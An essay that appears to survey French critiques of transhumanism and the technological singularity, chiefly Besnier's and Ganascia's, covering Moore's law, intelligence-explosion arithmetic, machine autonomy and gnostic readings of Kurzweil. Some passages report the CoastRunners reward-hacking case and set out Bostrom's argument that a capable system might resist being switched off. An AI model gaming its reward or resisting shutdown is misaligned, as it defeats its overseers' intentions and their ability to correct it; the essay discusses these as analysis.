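Besnier began the 2023 lecture by saying that he would discuss the fantasies and speculations that new technology produces, not make forecasts. In the 2019 text he explains that these deserve even scientists' attention because they reveal what people believe, hope and fear. These attitudes determine which research the public will accept, and governments increasingly consult them when they decide what to fund. A prophecy can therefore change what laboratories do even if it never comes true. He cites Calico, which Google set up to study ageing, and Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant firm, as companies influenced by such ideas.

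This makes his case unusually robust, because it is no weaker if the singularity never arrives. It also requires him to describe transhumanists' beliefs accurately, and he is less reliable on this. He told the same audience that transhumanists are generally libertarians who consider the state archaic, which does not describe Technoprog.

Besnier has focused more on artificial intelligence since 2017, when he told the magazine *La Vie* that he feared people would agree to shrink their humanity by letting it in everywhere (Labroux-Satabin, 2017). After ChatGPT's success, he signed a newspaper article with a mathematician and a journalist. *Intelligence artificielle* (Besnier, Besse and Duquesne) accepts that algorithms surpass people at some cognitive tasks, but argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has distorted discussion since the 1950s and that society is rushing ahead without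 examining the risks. Besnier has also worked with researchers at the French defence procurement agency. He was struck that drones, which everyone there had regarded as remote-controlled machines seven or eight years before, could now act on their own initiative.

Besnier's main philosophical claim about ChatGPT rests on a distinction between signs and signals. A sign invites another sign in reply and so begins a dialogue, whereas a signal, such as a red light, calls for behaviour and is not open to negotiation. Besnier says that ChatGPT only handles signals, because it calculates which word is likely to follow another. In his view, it lacks the intelligence that resists automatic reactions and can do useless things, such as writing poetry.

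André Comte-Sponville, the philosopher who chaired the session, had raised the difficulty before Besnier gave this explanation. Comte-Sponville had asked ChatGPT for an article, which he found flat but not stupid, and it had also written a passable love poem for his wife. Besnier's reply describes how the machine produces words. But he had defined a sign by what it invites the other person to do, and people do answer ChatGPT, argue with it and ask it to try again. To exclude ChatGPT, he would have to add that a sign needs someone who means it. That condition is defensible, but it is a claim about consciousness, which statistics about words do not establish.

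Chatbots also complicate the argument of *L'Homme simplifié*. The caller who had to press the star key can now explain his problem in whole sentences, even ambiguous ones. If such machines impoverish language, they must do so in another way, perhaps by sparing people the effort of finding their own words. In his more recent work, Besnier does not call for a retreat from technology. In *Entre Bioéthique et Transhumanisme*, written with the sociologist Raphaël Liogier, Besnier (2024) rejects both the idea that the posthuman is inevitable and a conservative appeal to nature. He proposes that transhumanists and their opponents are both trying to recover a taste for life.

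## Ganascia's argument from the limits of computing

Besnier's case against transhumanism would hold even if the singularity never came. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an artificial intelligence researcher who had studied engineering and philosophy, asked whether it could come at all. In *Is our human authenticity under threat from artificial intelligence?*, published in La Réserve Magazine, he traces part of his interest in the field to his military service. His unit examined night surveillance images, and he wondered whether a machine could spare people those nights at a screen. He became chair of the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research organisation, in September 2016, and published *Le mythe de la Singularité* in 2017.

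*Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017) is a 135-page essay directed at Kurzweil and Bostrom, and at public figures such as Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates who took the singularity seriously. Ganascia compares belief in the singularity to ancient gnosticism, but he also makes four logically independent claims about computing. Moore's law cannot continue forever. Speed alone does not make a computer more intelligent. Learning machines depend on categories and goals that people supply. And a machine that acts without supervision still does not choose its own ends.

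### Moore's law as a prediction

*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls Moore's law an economic and technical regularity rather than a law of nature, and points out that sixty years of success do not guarantee that it will continue. Ganascia regards extending it indefinitely as an unjustified induction. People in the industry disagree about whether it still holds. *Les promesses de la singularité technologique* (Leroux and Larivée, 2025), a critique that draws heavily on Ganascia's book, gives an example from 2022. The head of Nvidia declared Moore's law finished, and a few days later the head of Intel said it still held, while each was launching a product that his claim would help to sell.

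The size of atoms also limits how far transistors can shrink. In 2017 the switching part of the smallest transistors was about 20 nanometres long, roughly a hundred times the distance between neighbouring silicon atoms. Shrinking it a hundredfold in length and width would fit 10,000 times as many transistors on a chip, which is a little over thirteen doublings, or about 27 years at one doubling every two years. Engineers will have to stop well before that point, because electrons leak through barriers only a few atoms thick. Shrinking transistors therefore cannot by itself produce the thirty doublings that Kurzweil's date requires.

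Kurzweil would agree, since he expects a new technology to replace each exhausted one. He bases this on a broader law, which *Intelligence is not Artificial* summarises as order creating more order at an increasing rate, as it has for millions of years. Physics would allow computing power to keep doubling for many decades, according to *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), before it reached "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. A replacement of the kind Kurzweil describes has already happened. After ordinary processors stopped getting much faster in the mid-2000s, AI researchers turned to graphics chips, which do thousands of calculations at once.

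But Kurzweil's series includes only the replacements that worked. Passenger travel once sped up in a similar way, as trains replaced horses, propeller aircraft replaced trains on long journeys, and jets replaced propeller aircraft. An observer in 1960 could have drawn a rising curve through these speeds and predicted hypersonic passenger flights. Airliners today fly no faster than they did then, and Concorde, the exception, retired in 2003. Faster planes were physically possible, but they burned too much fuel and too few people would pay for them. Yehezkel Ben-Ari, a neurobiologist who reviewed Ganascia's book when it came out, finds it disconcerting that such projections also ignore outside shocks such as wars, famines and global warming (Ben-Ari 2017, *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution reviewed by the preachers*).

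Leroux and Larivée also accuse believers in the singularity of contradicting themselves, because they assume that Moore's law will continue smoothly and then predict a sudden break in history. This objection is much weaker. Just as water warms steadily and then boils, a smooth increase in computing power could have abrupt consequences once machines became better than people at some job.

Ganascia's point about induction therefore defeats any claim to certainty. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil presents the singularity as inevitable, which no curve drawn through past machines can show. But the point about induction doesn't settle whether machines will ever overtake people, because they may not need many more doublings. In 2017 the world's fastest computer, China's Sunway TaihuLight, performed about 9 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, more than four times Kurzweil's estimate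 for a human brain. If that estimate is anywhere near right, hardware fast enough to match a brain already existed when Ganascia's book appeared.

### Faster is not more intelligent

Ganascia also argues that a technology whose capacities grow exponentially will not necessarily overtake human beings. TaihuLight is good evidence for this, since nobody thought it was intelligent. Ganascia had already made the argument three years before the book, in an interview with Stephan-Eloïse Gras, *De l'intelligence artificielle aux humanités numériques* (2014). In the interview he also disputes Kurzweil's claim to be only repeating what John von Neumann said about the exponential growth of technology, objecting that von Neumann said something else.

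Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, makes a similar point in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), where he observes that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) replies that a machine might have better ways of representing the world as well as greater speed, which would also improve the quality of its thinking.

Ganascia is right that faster chips do not guarantee the necessary software. Kurzweil had conceded this point and relied on brain scans to supply the software.

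Leroux and Larivée go further, saying that more computing power brings only quantitative improvement, so an improved AI would do what it has always done, but more quickly and reliably. Ganascia's own account of the history of neural networks at the parliamentary hearing of January 2017 counts against this. In the record published by the Assemblée nationale, he explains that in 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that a three-layer network of simple artificial neurons could carry out any logical function. But setting the connections between the layers by hand was very tedious. Marvin Minsky tried to automate it in his doctoral thesis and failed. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron managed it in 1959, but only for two layers, which could not do much. In 1986 researchers found a practical method, backpropagation, which measures the error in the network's answer and works backwards through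 the layers to correct each connection.

Neural networks nevertheless remained one technique among many until about 2010, when researchers began training much deeper ones, with thirteen layers in Ganascia's example. He called the results stunning, especially in image recognition. In an article for The UNESCO Courier's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he says that the power of the machines made it possible to exploit such enormous quantities of data. Researchers also needed the method of 1986, but it took fast machines to make that method capable of recognising a face. Greater computing power has since given language models new abilities in the same way, on a larger scale.

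### Human labels and human goals

Ganascia's third claim concerns how machines learn. He told La Réserve Magazine that machines are intelligent only through the intelligence that people give them. He says that artificial intelligence is a scientific discipline and objects to calling any particular machine "an artificial intelligence".

The most successful technique of the time fitted this description well. Jean Ponce, a specialist in computer vision, explained it in a debate at the Sorbonne, transcribed in April's *À quand un Nobel pour une Intelligence artificielle ?* (2018). In supervised learning, people give a program many images with labels such as "dog", "cat" or "apple". The program adjusts its internal settings, which Ponce compared to turning knobs, until it predicts the labels as well as it can. It can then label new images if they resemble the ones it learned from. If the examples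 are biased, the results will be too, and the program will not detect the bias. Ponce said that such a program can at best solve the problem it was given. He saw no sign that the singularity was any closer than it had been twenty years earlier.

Such programs also needed far more examples than a child does. Ganascia told the hearing that Google's FaceNet recognised faces with 99.63 per cent accuracy, but only after training on 200 million images. Gérard Sabah, a retired CNRS researcher who spoke after him, added that a program which groups pictures of cats does not understand what a cat is and cannot answer other questions about cats.

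Leroux and Larivée report a stronger conclusion from Ganascia's book. When a program finds a cancer on an X-ray, it applies medical knowledge that people have transferred to it, so it processes knowledge without producing any. This was already wrong in 2017. In 1996 an automated prover at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1930s, so nobody could have transferred the proof to it. Ganascia himself wrote in a 2018 article that computers were proving theorems, or helping to prove them, and AI systems have proved many more since.

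AlphaGo, which Ganascia also discussed at the hearing, learned partly from its own games. In March 2016, in its second game against the Korean champion Lee Sedol, it played a move that it calculated a human player had a one in ten thousand chance of choosing. Commentators at first took the move for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. It would be hard to describe the move as the result of processing only what people already knew.

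Neither example contradicts the part of the claim about goals. People chose the Robbins conjecture for the prover and Go for AlphaGo, and they defined what counted as success. The machines found ways to succeed that people had not thought of. How reassuring this is depends on whether setting a machine's goal is enough to keep it under human control.

### An explosion without Moore's law

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't rely on Moore's law, so Ganascia's first objection does not apply to it. Once a machine was better than people at designing machines, as Good imagined, it could improve its own programs on the chips it already had. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) distinguishes theories in which an AI system improves itself from those based on broad technical progress, such as Kurzweil's.

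*Can Intelligence Explode?* illustrates how fast this might go with a simple calculation taken from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that human researchers need two years to double the speed of computers, and that AI systems as capable as these researchers then take over the work. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. An infinite number of doublings would take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. Physical limits would prevent an infinite number, but speeds could still rise enormously before reaching those limits, and Moore's law would then fail because computers were improving faster than it predicts.

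The obvious objection is that each doubling gets harder. Economists at Stanford and MIT estimated that keeping chips on pace with Moore's law took about eighteen times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Over some twenty-one doublings, each one therefore required about 15 per cent more work than the last. If every doubling requires g times as much work as the one before, the total time is 2/(1 − g/2) years, which is finite as long as g is less than 2. With g at 1.15, the total is about 4.7 years instead of four, so diminishing returns on this scale would hardly delay the explosion.

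A more serious weakness of the calculation is that it assumes research depends only on how fast the researchers think. A chip factory takes several years to build, and a machine that thinks a thousand times faster would still have to wait for it. Walsh lists diminishing returns and other obstacles to self-improvement and concludes that a singularity is improbable, but he says he is not predicting that AI will fail to surpass human intelligence. *AGI Safety Literature Review* reports the criticism that Kurzweil's evidence lacks rigour, but still considers it a distinct possibility that machines will match people within a few decades and quickly overtake them. Refuting Kurzweil is therefore not enough to refute the prediction people care about, that machines will surpass human intelligence.

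Ganascia knew about the scenario of machines that build better machines. When an interviewer raised a version of it in 2024, he replied that a machine that rewrites its own program is an example of machine learning, which is nothing new, and that the real question is whether the machine has a will. But Good's machine does not need a will, because its owners could tell it to design a better machine and would have strong commercial reasons to do so.

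### Technical and moral autonomy

Ganascia distinguishes between technical and moral autonomy. A machine has technical autonomy if it can go from taking in information to making a decision without a person involved at each step. Moral autonomy is the ability to choose one's own ends, which is close to the older philosophical sense of autonomy as giving oneself one's own law. A self-driving car that decides when to brake or change lanes has technical autonomy but not moral autonomy, because the passenger chooses where to go.

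In The UNESCO Courier, Ganascia writes that machines have only technical autonomy. They can mislead people making decisions, but they have no will of their own and remain subject to the objectives people give them. He concludes that they pose "no existential threat to humanity".

The distinction explains why nobody should blame a drone for the people it kills, since someone chose to send it and decided what it could attack. It also rules out the film plot in which a computer becomes conscious and resents its makers. It was a broadly correct description of the machines of 2018.

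The argument doesn't support the conclusion about danger, because a machine can do harm by pursuing exactly the objective it was given. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and rewarded it for points, assuming this would make it try to win. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average. It had no will of its own and disobeyed no one, but the researchers had rewarded something slightly different from what they wanted.

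The boat's mistake hurt nobody because it happened in a game. In the book that made him one of Ganascia's targets, Bostrom worries that a far more capable system could make the same kind of mistake with real resources. Almost any goal gives such a system a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. It might therefore resist its owners even if it did not value its own survival. This argument assumes that the machine is very capable and that its objective is badly specified. Both assumptions are open to dispute, but Ganascia's distinction does not address either of them.

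Ganascia also has weak grounds for saying that machines could never be that capable. In the same article he describes the founding conjecture of AI research, that every cognitive function can be described precisely enough for a computer to reproduce it. He writes that more than sixty years of work have neither disproved nor irrefutably proved this conjecture, and adds that machines already exceed human faculties in most fields. At the hearing, Sabah likewise said that science had proved strong AI neither possible nor impossible, but he was more cautious. Since such systems can learn and modify themselves, he asked how anyone could guarantee their properties and keep control of them.

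Ganascia might reply that he has described a possible accident, and that accidents are a matter for good engineering. That is a fair answer for most machines, but engineers usually learn from failures, and they could not learn from one that destroyed humanity. He does recognise that machines can cause harm without ill will. In an interview with Le Quotidien du Médecin, he says that if machines made the decisions, doctors might eventually lose their skills and simply carry out instructions. He expects AI to help them search the medical literature instead, a much more modest role than the one Alexandre foresaw.

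Ganascia denies machines a will because, he says, their autonomy consists only of material chains of cause and effect. Like Ferry, he would also need to explain why the same reasoning does not apply to human brains.

### The singularity and general intelligence after ChatGPT

In 2024 Yann Gourvennec interviewed Ganascia for Visionary Marketing's *AGI (General Artificial Intelligence), Myth or Reality?* and asked whether ChatGPT had made him ready to reconsider. "Absolutely not," he said. He admitted that he had learned something about language from the machines. People had thought language was mainly a matter of grammar, syntax and vocabulary, but a program could reproduce linguistic ability with probabilities, which he found exciting. He also enjoyed setting chatbots logic puzzles and watching them fail, though newer models solve most such puzzles.

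Ganascia's main clarification was to separate the singularity from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to reproduce all human cognitive functions. He describes the singularity as a turning point in history, after which machines replace or enslave people, or people survive by copying their minds into machines. AGI is only the ability to build machines with very great intellectual power, and doesn't involve copying minds. Bostrom's superintelligence, which exceeds human intelligence, is a third idea. Ganascia thinks the three are related, since the singularity assumes that general intelligence is possible, but that people should not use the terms interchangeably.

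This is an improvement on much of the French debate. It also limits what the 2017 book achieved, because an argument against a sudden rupture in 2045 leaves open whether AGI could arrive gradually. Ganascia pointed out that Vinge had predicted the singularity for 2023 and that it had not come. Vinge did write "within thirty years" in 1993, but his range extended to 2030.

Ganascia also makes a separate argument against AGI, that intelligence cannot be general because it varies from one individual to another. He cites Howard Gardner, an American psychologist who holds that people have several distinct intelligences, and brain scans showing that different people use different areas for the same task. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a related criticism of Kurzweil and Bostrom, who seem to assume that all intelligent beings can be ranked on a single scale. If there are several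 scales, it may be impossible to say whether a brilliant chess player is more intelligent than a brilliant novelist. But a machine that was better than people on every scale would surpass them however the scales were weighted. Ganascia had defined AGI as reproducing all the cognitive functions, which does not require those functions to have anything in common.

Ganascia allows that machines may come to perform each function better than people, but he says they would still not be more intelligent, because they have no consciousness. That is a choice about how to use the word "intelligent", and it would not help a radiologist or a programmer whose job a machine could do.

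Ganascia distinguishes three meanings of consciousness. The first is the consciousness people often attribute to machines in everyday speech, for instance when they say that a robot vacuum cleaner knows where the dust is. He sees no harm in this. The second is a machine's ability to examine its past decisions and do better next time. His own team works on programs that weigh the consequences of an action against moral rules before they act. The third is emotion. A car with feelings might refuse to drive its owner to the beach because of the sand and go to a cinema with a clean car park instead. Ganascia says that such a machine would be a disaster and that fortunately it doesn't exist.

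He is less careful in describing a 2023 report on machine consciousness signed by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and other researchers. The report concluded that no existing system was conscious, but it found no obvious technical barrier to building one that met its criteria. Ganascia, however, says it found signs of consciousness in present machines.

On the question of will, Ganascia cites Blaise Pascal, who built a mechanical calculator in the 1640s. Pascal wrote that the machine's effects came closer to thought than anything animals do, but that it did nothing that would lead anyone to say it had a will, as animals do. Ganascia thinks this is still true of computers. If he is right, computers remain tools, and the people to watch are their owners. He names Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who would decide what went into the heads of people who accepted his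 brain implants.

He had made a similar accusation in 2017, when he compared the technology leaders who warn about AI to firefighters who start fires. He suggested that hubris and a desire for publicity and political advantage drove them. In 2024 he rejected the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and said that in all his years of research he had never seen a "non-human mind". The letter is mixed evidence for his suspicion. Altman, whom he distrusts most, did not sign it, and Bengio, who did, was a university professor with no such system to sell. But Musk signed it in the same month he registered his own AI company.

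## Ganascia's reading of the singularity as gnosticism

Ganascia found the technical case for the singularity weak, so he tried to explain why so many intelligent people believed in it. He argued that they had revived, in the language of computing, something close to gnosticism, a family of ancient religious movements that believed the material world was badly made and sought to escape it through secret knowledge.

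### The botched world

The gnostics, who take their name from *gnosis*, the Greek word for knowledge, flourished in the Roman Empire in the second and third centuries. Scholars long knew them mainly through Christian opponents such as Irenaeus, the bishop of Lyon, who wrote against them around 180. In 1945 farmers near Nag Hammadi in Egypt dug up a jar of old books containing about fifty texts, many of them gnostic.

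One of these, the *Secret Book of John*, tells the story fairly completely. The true God is perfect and remote, and lesser divine beings flow from him. One of them, Wisdom, tries to produce something on her own and gives birth to a misshapen creature called Yaldabaoth. He steals some of her power and uses it to make the material world. He knows nothing of what is above him, so he announces that he is the only God. The gnostics identified this ignorant craftsman, or demiurge, with the creator in Genesis. Yaldabaoth is then tricked into breathing the stolen power into Adam, so every human body contains some of a power that does not belong in the world.

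People in this story need knowledge more than forgiveness. A messenger from outside tells them where their spirit came from, and those who understand can escape the demiurge and return there. The followers of Valentinus, a gnostic teacher in Rome, thought only some people had the right nature for this and others were too material to be saved.

Hans Jonas, the philosopher whose image of the newborn child Besnier borrowed, did much to shape the modern picture of gnosticism. He began analysing gnosis in the late 1920s as a student of Martin Heidegger and Rudolf Bultmann, and according to *Une aventure cosmothéandrique*, he planned at the same time to reject philosophies that flee the world. The French historian Henri-Charles Puech added an account of gnostic time. He argued that the Greeks pictured time as a circle, Christians as a straight line from the creation to the last judgement, and gnostics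 as a broken line, because they believed that salvation interrupts history from outside and does not depend on what came before.

### Four resemblances

Ganascia's comparison starts from the low opinion that both groups have of nature. There is good evidence that transhumanists hold this opinion. Calheiros (2019), in *Aspirations métaphysiques et attentes eschatologiques chez les transhumanistes*, describes Max More's 1999 letter to "Mother Nature", which proposes amendments to the human constitution that would end the tyranny of ageing and death. But More also thanks Mother Nature and says she probably did her best, which no gnostic would have said of Yaldabaoth. Jonas himself, comparing gnosticism with existentialism in 1952, observed that the gnostics thought nature was hostile, whereas modern people think it is indifferent. Transhumanists who complain about evolution are complaining about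 an unplanned process, which an engineer can hope to improve without wanting to escape the natural world.

The second resemblance is the belief that the mind can be separated from the body. Calheiros describes uploading, the copying of a mind onto a computer, as a way of getting rid of the dross of incarnation and becoming pure mind and information, which sounds very gnostic. But Calheiros also reports that most transhumanists want to keep the body, improve it with technology and join it to an artificial intelligence.

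Even uploading doesn't need a gnostic view of the mind. Most believers in uploading think the mind is a pattern in the brain, and a pattern can be transferred without being a spirit, as when a piece of music is copied from a disc to a telephone. Leroux and Larivée are therefore mistaken when they claim that uploading requires dualism, the doctrine that mind and body are separate things, because otherwise there would be nothing to transfer. The believers may be wrong about the mind, but their error would be a materialist one. Their view also implies that someone could run the same upload twice, which would have baffled a gnostic.

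In gnosticism, secret knowledge saves the few who have it. The closest thing in Kurzweil is his advice on staying alive until the technology arrives. In 2004 he and the doctor Terry Grossman published a health guide whose subtitle promised that readers could live long enough to live forever. Following the advice might give readers a better chance of surviving until then than people who have never heard of it. But the advice isn't secret, since Kurzweil's books are sold in airport bookshops. The machines, rather than the knowledge, would save people, and they would work just as well on someone who had never read him.

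Finally, in Ganascia's reading, both groups expect a rupture that ends ordinary history, but Puech's distinction counts against him here. Kurzweil derives the singularity from a curve that he traces back through computers, writing and the first living cells, so it doesn't interrupt history from outside. It looks like a break only to people who cannot see past it. On Puech's diagram that is a straight line, which puts Kurzweil with the Christians.

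The *Secret Book of John* contains a closer parallel than any of these. When Adam stands up, the powers that made him realise that he is more intelligent than they are, and they throw him down into the lowest region of matter. Here the makers lose control of what they have made, which puts the engineers in the place of the demiurge. La Réserve Magazine quotes Ganascia calling the fear of a machine takeover an "ancestral myth of the creature turning against the creator". In the gnostic version, though, the reader is meant to side with the creature.

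Kurzweil and the gnostics differ most over where salvation takes place. The gnostics wanted to escape the universe, while Kurzweil wants intelligence to spread through it until, in his phrase, the universe wakes up. He must see some value in matter, since he hopes to turn dead matter into thinking matter.

The comparison with gnosticism fits people who fear advanced AI even less well. Stephen Hawking, one of the public figures Ganascia criticizes, warned that AI might end the human race, but he did not promise salvation. A person can hold that view while being content to have a body and wanting human life to continue as before.

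### A crystal in the wrong shape

Ganascia's reading does not require Kurzweil to have read the gnostics. Jonas used the word "pseudomorphosis" for a belief hidden in a foreign form. He took the term from the historian Oswald Spengler, who had taken it from mineralogy. A cube of pyrite buried in wet ground can slowly turn into iron oxide while keeping its shape, so anyone going by the shape would misidentify the mineral. Jonas thought something similar had happened in the ancient world, where religious ideas from the East had to be expressed in the vocabulary of Greek philosophy because educated people had no other.

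The comparison with a pseudomorph suits Ganascia's complaint. He thinks the prophets of the singularity have kept the outward form of a science, with its graphs and forecasts, but filled it with an old hope of escape. A mineralogist can test a suspected pseudomorph by analyzing what the crystal is made of. The equivalent here would be to check Kurzweil's data and equations, which would bring the argument back to computing.

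Treating gnosticism as something that can recur is also problematic. *Jonasian Gnosticism* argues that Jonas saw it as a single episode, highly influential but isolated in time. Later historians, among them Michael Williams and Karen King, doubted that the ancient groups had enough in common to deserve one name. The political philosopher Eric Voegelin had already applied the word to communism, positivism and much of modern politics, and a label broad enough to cover Valentinus, Lenin and Kurzweil explains very little about any of them.

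### Gnostic or millenarian?

*Is transhumanism a form of gnosis?* (Deprez, 2019) tests the critics' description of transhumanists as gnostic. Deprez applies a definition of gnosis from Jonas to the two ideas that seem to fit it best, the rejection of the body and the singularity. He concludes that it is right to see transhumanism in religious terms but difficult to see it as gnostic. He suggests "neo-Joachimism" instead, after Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot from Calabria who divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, and taught that the third was about to begin on earth.

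Joachim's followers belong to the wider tradition of millenarianism, the expectation that God will soon transform the world for the benefit of the faithful. The name comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation. The historian Norman Cohn defined the salvation that such movements expect as collective, earthly, imminent, total and miraculous. Kurzweil's singularity meets the first four conditions fairly well, but not the last, because he expects engineers to bring it about. It still fits Cohn's definition much better than gnosticism does, since gnosticism promised an individual escape from the earth and did not depend on a date.

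Ganascia's own side compared the singularity to both gnosticism and monotheism. The library catalogue summary of his book calls the singularity a "nouveau millénarisme", and Ben-Ari, reviewing the book, was struck by the parallel it draws with the monotheistic religions and their faith in a better world. But gnostics and monotheists fundamentally disagreed about whether the creator had made a good world, so a belief that reminds readers of both probably resembles them only loosely.

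Calheiros traces Kurzweil's ideas to the Jesuit Teilhard de Chardin. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil cites the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler, who drew on Teilhard. Like Teilhard, Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into stages of growing complexity. In the last stages of both schemes, biology fuses with technology and then a collective mind arrives, which Teilhard called the Omega Point. Kurzweil also calls the undertaking essentially spiritual. This is evidence of religious influence, specifically from a priest who loved the material world.

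Transhumanism's secular ancestry is at least as convincing as its gnostic one. Dounot quotes Francis Bacon's list of things that science might one day do, including prolonging life, slowing ageing and restoring some degree of youth. Condorcet, writing during the French Revolution, expected a time when people would die only from accidents or from an ever slower decline, with no fixed limit to their lives. Neither man relied on the gnostic idea of a demiurge. Dounot also warns against assuming that an idea's resemblance to an older one shows conscious borrowing, since both may simply have drawn on ideas in general circulation.

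The millenarian reading also has critics. Ill Will's *End of Technics* rejects it and treats the singularity as an allegory of how much power people have already given to technology. But an allegorical reading doesn't account for Kurzweil's prediction, which names a specific year and can therefore turn out to be wrong.

### What a resemblance can prove

Even if every gnostic doctrine had a counterpart in Kurzweil's ideas, that would not show he was wrong. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had begun from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and his theory looked much like the first verse of Genesis. The astronomer Fred Hoyle, an atheist, disliked the theory partly because of this resemblance, though it was not evidence for or against the theory. In 1965 two American radio astronomers reported a faint radiation coming from every part of the sky, much as the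 theory implied, and most physicists then accepted it.

French transhumanists have made the same point with the older story of Icarus. Calheiros quotes one of them, Cyril Gazengel, who observed that human flight was a myth until it became real about a century ago.

François Kammerer, a philosopher then at the University of Paris IV, went further and embraced the religious description. In *Singularité technologique, Singularité théologique* (2013), he argues that an atheist who believes only in the material universe should take seriously the possibility of a "theogony", the birth of a god or of something very like one. Atheism denies that a god exists or has existed, but this doesn't rule out engineers building one. Ganascia's criticism that the singularity is a religious idea would therefore not embarrass Kammerer.

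Ganascia could make a better, statistical argument. People have been announcing the end of the present age for at least two thousand years, and so far they have all been wrong. William Miller, an American farmer, convinced tens of thousands of people that Christ would return by 1844. If the singularity belongs with such prophecies, it looks unlikely even before anyone examines the technology.

The value of this comparison depends on whether the singularity belongs with religious prophecies. Miller derived his date from the Book of Daniel, while Kurzweil derived his from the price of computing, which is a bad basis for a date but not a religious one. An apocalyptic story can also contain a correct technical prediction. In 1914 H. G. Wells published a novel in which atomic bombs destroyed the world's great cities and a better society rose from the ruins. Atomic bombs existed thirty-one years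 later, but the better society did not follow, so perhaps predictions of paradise deserve more suspicion than predictions of new technology.

The religious reading can also make people more careful about whom they trust. Someone who believes in the singularity only because Kurzweil does should want to know whether his belief rests on evidence or on a wish. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, his date for the singularity, so he could hope to live to see it. The suspicion that forecasters place such events just within their own lifetimes is called the Maes-Garreau law. But when Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in 2012, in a database with 95 dated predictions about AI, they did not find it.

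The gnostic comparison therefore has a narrower use than Ganascia gave it. If Kurzweil's forecast fails on technical grounds, an old hope of escaping death may explain why people found it attractive anyway. But the technical case has to come first, because the same kind of explanation would work equally well against a true belief. It would also work against Ganascia's own belief that machines will always be tools, since it is easy to think of comforting reasons for holding it.

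### Firefighters who start fires

Ganascia had a different explanation for why technology leaders warned about AI while spending heavily to build it. He called them *pompiers pyromanes*, firefighters who start fires, and attributed their behavior to hubris and a desire for publicity and political gain.

Publicity is a possible motive because a firm that says its product might overpower humanity is also saying that the product is extremely powerful. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would not release the full version of a language model called GPT-2 because people might misuse it. Newspapers around the world described the program as too dangerous to publish, and OpenAI published it that November. Elon Musk told people that computers would soon be cleverer than they were, and he founded a company to make brain implants meant to help them keep up.

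Ganascia told La Réserve Magazine that democratic states are tied to a territory and to strict rules, whereas the digital world gives unlimited space to powers that answer to nobody. On this view, the companies have a political motive to talk about rebellious machines, because such talk draws attention away from their own power. The French institute of international relations (Ifri, 2024) likewise counts the myth of the singularity and the risk of extinction among the stories that shape both the development of AI and the first attempts to regulate it. In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the US Senate to require licences for the most capable models, which would have been harder for small competitors to get than for OpenAI. A month later, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI law.

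Leroux and Larivée add their own hypothesis that companies warn the public about their creations, rather than about themselves, so that people will keep trusting the companies. They suggest that the warning also carries no risk for the companies, because if the disaster never comes, everyone will be relieved and no one will complain. They compare this to the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. The comparison is awkward because programmers had spent years correcting the fault, and their work prevented at least some of the feared failures.

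However, warnings about AI are older than the companies that now issue them. Alan Turing said in 1951 that machines would probably take control at some stage, and I. J. Good added in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be safe only if it were docile enough to tell people how to control it. Neither had a product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, famous for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers. That same month he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed it too, but his commercial interest does not affect whether the statement is true.

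Leroux and Larivée appeal here to the sociologist Robert Merton, who held that scientists should be disinterested. Merton's norm is a good reason to check what an interested party says, but not to believe the opposite. The physicist Leo Szilard was right about the danger of the atomic bomb, though he had done as much as anyone to start its development. He read Wells's novel, patented the nuclear chain reaction, pressed the American government to build the bomb and then, in July 1945, petitioned the president not to drop it on Japan without warning.

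Ganascia's comparison of the companies to firefighters who start fires is awkward for him, because such firefighters start real fires. If the danger is a myth, the companies are closer to people who raise a false alarm, but if the comparison holds, the danger is real and someone should respond to it. Ganascia could answer that the fire stands for the companies' growing power or the panic they spread. Either answer would be consistent, but the accusation would then have no bearing on whether machines could escape control.

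### Believers and atheists after 2017

The religious charge became common in France after Ganascia's book, and people used it for quite different purposes. In *Dieu et la Silicon Valley* ("God and Silicon Valley", 2020), Éric Salobir, a Dominican priest who advises on technology, argued almost the reverse of Ganascia's case, that Silicon Valley lacks a sense of the sacred. According to a 2023 study guide to the book from Laïcs dominicains, he also saw a contradiction in the public, who dread the singularity yet submit to their devices without much thought.

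An article in La Vie des idées (2025) repeats the accusation without the theology. It calls transhumanist talk the main ideology of Silicon Valley, in the service of Californian industry, and objects to words such as "intelligence" and "learning" because they attribute to machines what belongs to persons. It also wrongly names Kurzweil as the founder of the transhumanist movement. More, Bostrom and Pearce, none of whom ran a technology giant, have better claims.

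The best-known use of the religious comparison came from Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI firm Mistral, who told the *New York Times* in April 2024 that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God". He said he was a strong atheist and so did not believe in AGI. *Mistral boss says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI outsmarting humans* (Hogg, 2025) reports the remark along with Mensch's view that workers would have to retrain within about two years.

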